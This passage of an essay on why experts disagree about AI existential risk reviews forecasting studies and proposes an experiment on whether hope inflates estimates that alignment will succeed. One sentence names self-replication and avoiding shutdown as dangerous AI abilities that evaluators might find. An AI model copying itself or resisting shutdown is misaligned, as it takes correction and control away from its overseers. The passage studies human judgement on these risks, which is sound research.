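Field also tested the effect of new arguments by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. One was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk, and the other three warned about dangerous technology. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each reading, and one short passage is a weak test of how years of reading affect concern.

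The debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised was a much stronger test. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet neither group's estimates changed much. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 was released.

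The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

So the two groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they lacked shared facts. They weighed the same arguments differently. The worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The worried group also started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

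Hope could influence which kinds of argument a person trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible influence, but they did not measure anyone's hopes. The personality differences they suspected also had little to do with optimism. The sceptics answered emails and met deadlines more reliably, which suggests they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences.

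Evidence is mixed on whether high risk estimates reflect general pessimism. Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who expected more danger from AI also tended to expect more from apparently unrelated catastrophes. But AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* spot-checked several pairs of doom-related questions in a survey of machine-learning researchers and found no apparent correlation between the answers. Both findings could be right, since pessimists may be drawn to studying disasters but have no special reason to go into machine learning.

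Hope also does not easily explain why opinions have changed over time. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the share of machine-learning researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The surveys reached different people, but it seems more likely that rapid progress in AI alarmed some researchers than that they stopped wanting a good future.

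### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would need to create differences in hope, because almost all AI researchers already want alignment to succeed. It could recruit about 540 of them from lists of conference authors and safety staff, so that its organizers would know who declined to take part, which they couldn't learn from an open invitation on a forum.

The first step would be to ask participants separately how much they want alignment to succeed, how often they think about it, how they feel about its chances and what probability they give it. They would also fill in a trait optimism questionnaire. Everyone would get the same definition of success, deadline and assumption about the speed of AI progress.

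The experimenters would then randomly divide the participants into three groups, who would each do a ten-minute writing exercise several times over a month:

- The first group would picture an ordinary day in a world where alignment has succeeded, including what it means for people they love.
- The second would picture a day after it has failed, in as much detail.
- The third would describe how an inspector could check whether an AI system was aligned.

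The second group would picture failure, because picturing any outcome vividly may make it seem more likely. If picturing failure lowered estimates of success as much as picturing success raised them, imagination would explain the results better than desire. The third group would think about success without dwelling on how good it would be. No one in any group would explain why alignment might succeed or plan how to bring it about, since either can make people more optimistic without changing how much they hope for success.

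The experimenters would also have to check that the first exercise made people more hopeful. If it did not, a lack of change would not show whether hope affects probability estimates.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates of existential risk from AI by 89 people at a Harvard event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Without a comparison group of similar people who missed the event, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments, the mood in the room or a wish to agree with the speakers.

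Asking for estimates beforehand as well as afterwards makes the experiment much more sensitive. Suppose that researchers' log odds of success have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that answers a month apart have a correlation of 0.9. The experimenters would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2, compared with about 880 if they asked only afterwards. Detecting a shift of 0.65, like the hopeful researcher's, would take only about 17 people in each group with both sets of answers. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the experimenters should include a few extra participants who are asked only at the end.

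After the exercises, everyone would answer the same questions each month for a year or two. This is feasible because 264 experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel answered the same question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart. The study should include people who are about to change jobs. The researchers should also tell a randomly chosen group of participants that their estimates will be published with their names and employers, and promise the others anonymity. The explanations would then predict different results.

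| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hope raises estimates | Picturing success raises estimates more than picturing failure lowers them |
| Estimates raise hope | Good news raises estimates first and hope later, and the exercise changes only hope |
| Temperament affects both | Trait optimists also give higher odds to good events unrelated to AI |
| Selection | New staff at different employers already disagree on their first day |
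| Employer incentives | Disagreement between employers grows over time, and is larger when answers carry names |
| Different evidence | Disagreement shrinks when everyone reads the same unpublished results |

Several of these could be true at once. The results could also overlap, because new staff are exposed to both their employer's private evidence and its incentives. The study would therefore need to share unpublished results with some people from every organisation.

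Finally, participants should forecast the results of safety tests that will finish within the year, including tests of methods they hope will work. If picturing success raised the first group's estimates, the results would show whether it had made them too hopeful or had corrected excessive gloom. Good scores would not prove that someone's long-run estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

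A month of writing exercises would still be a weak substitute for hoping throughout a career. If the exercises shifted estimates by 0.2 in log odds, years of hope might shift them further, or people might get used to hoping and correct for it. The monthly answers would show whether the shift faded once the exercises stopped.
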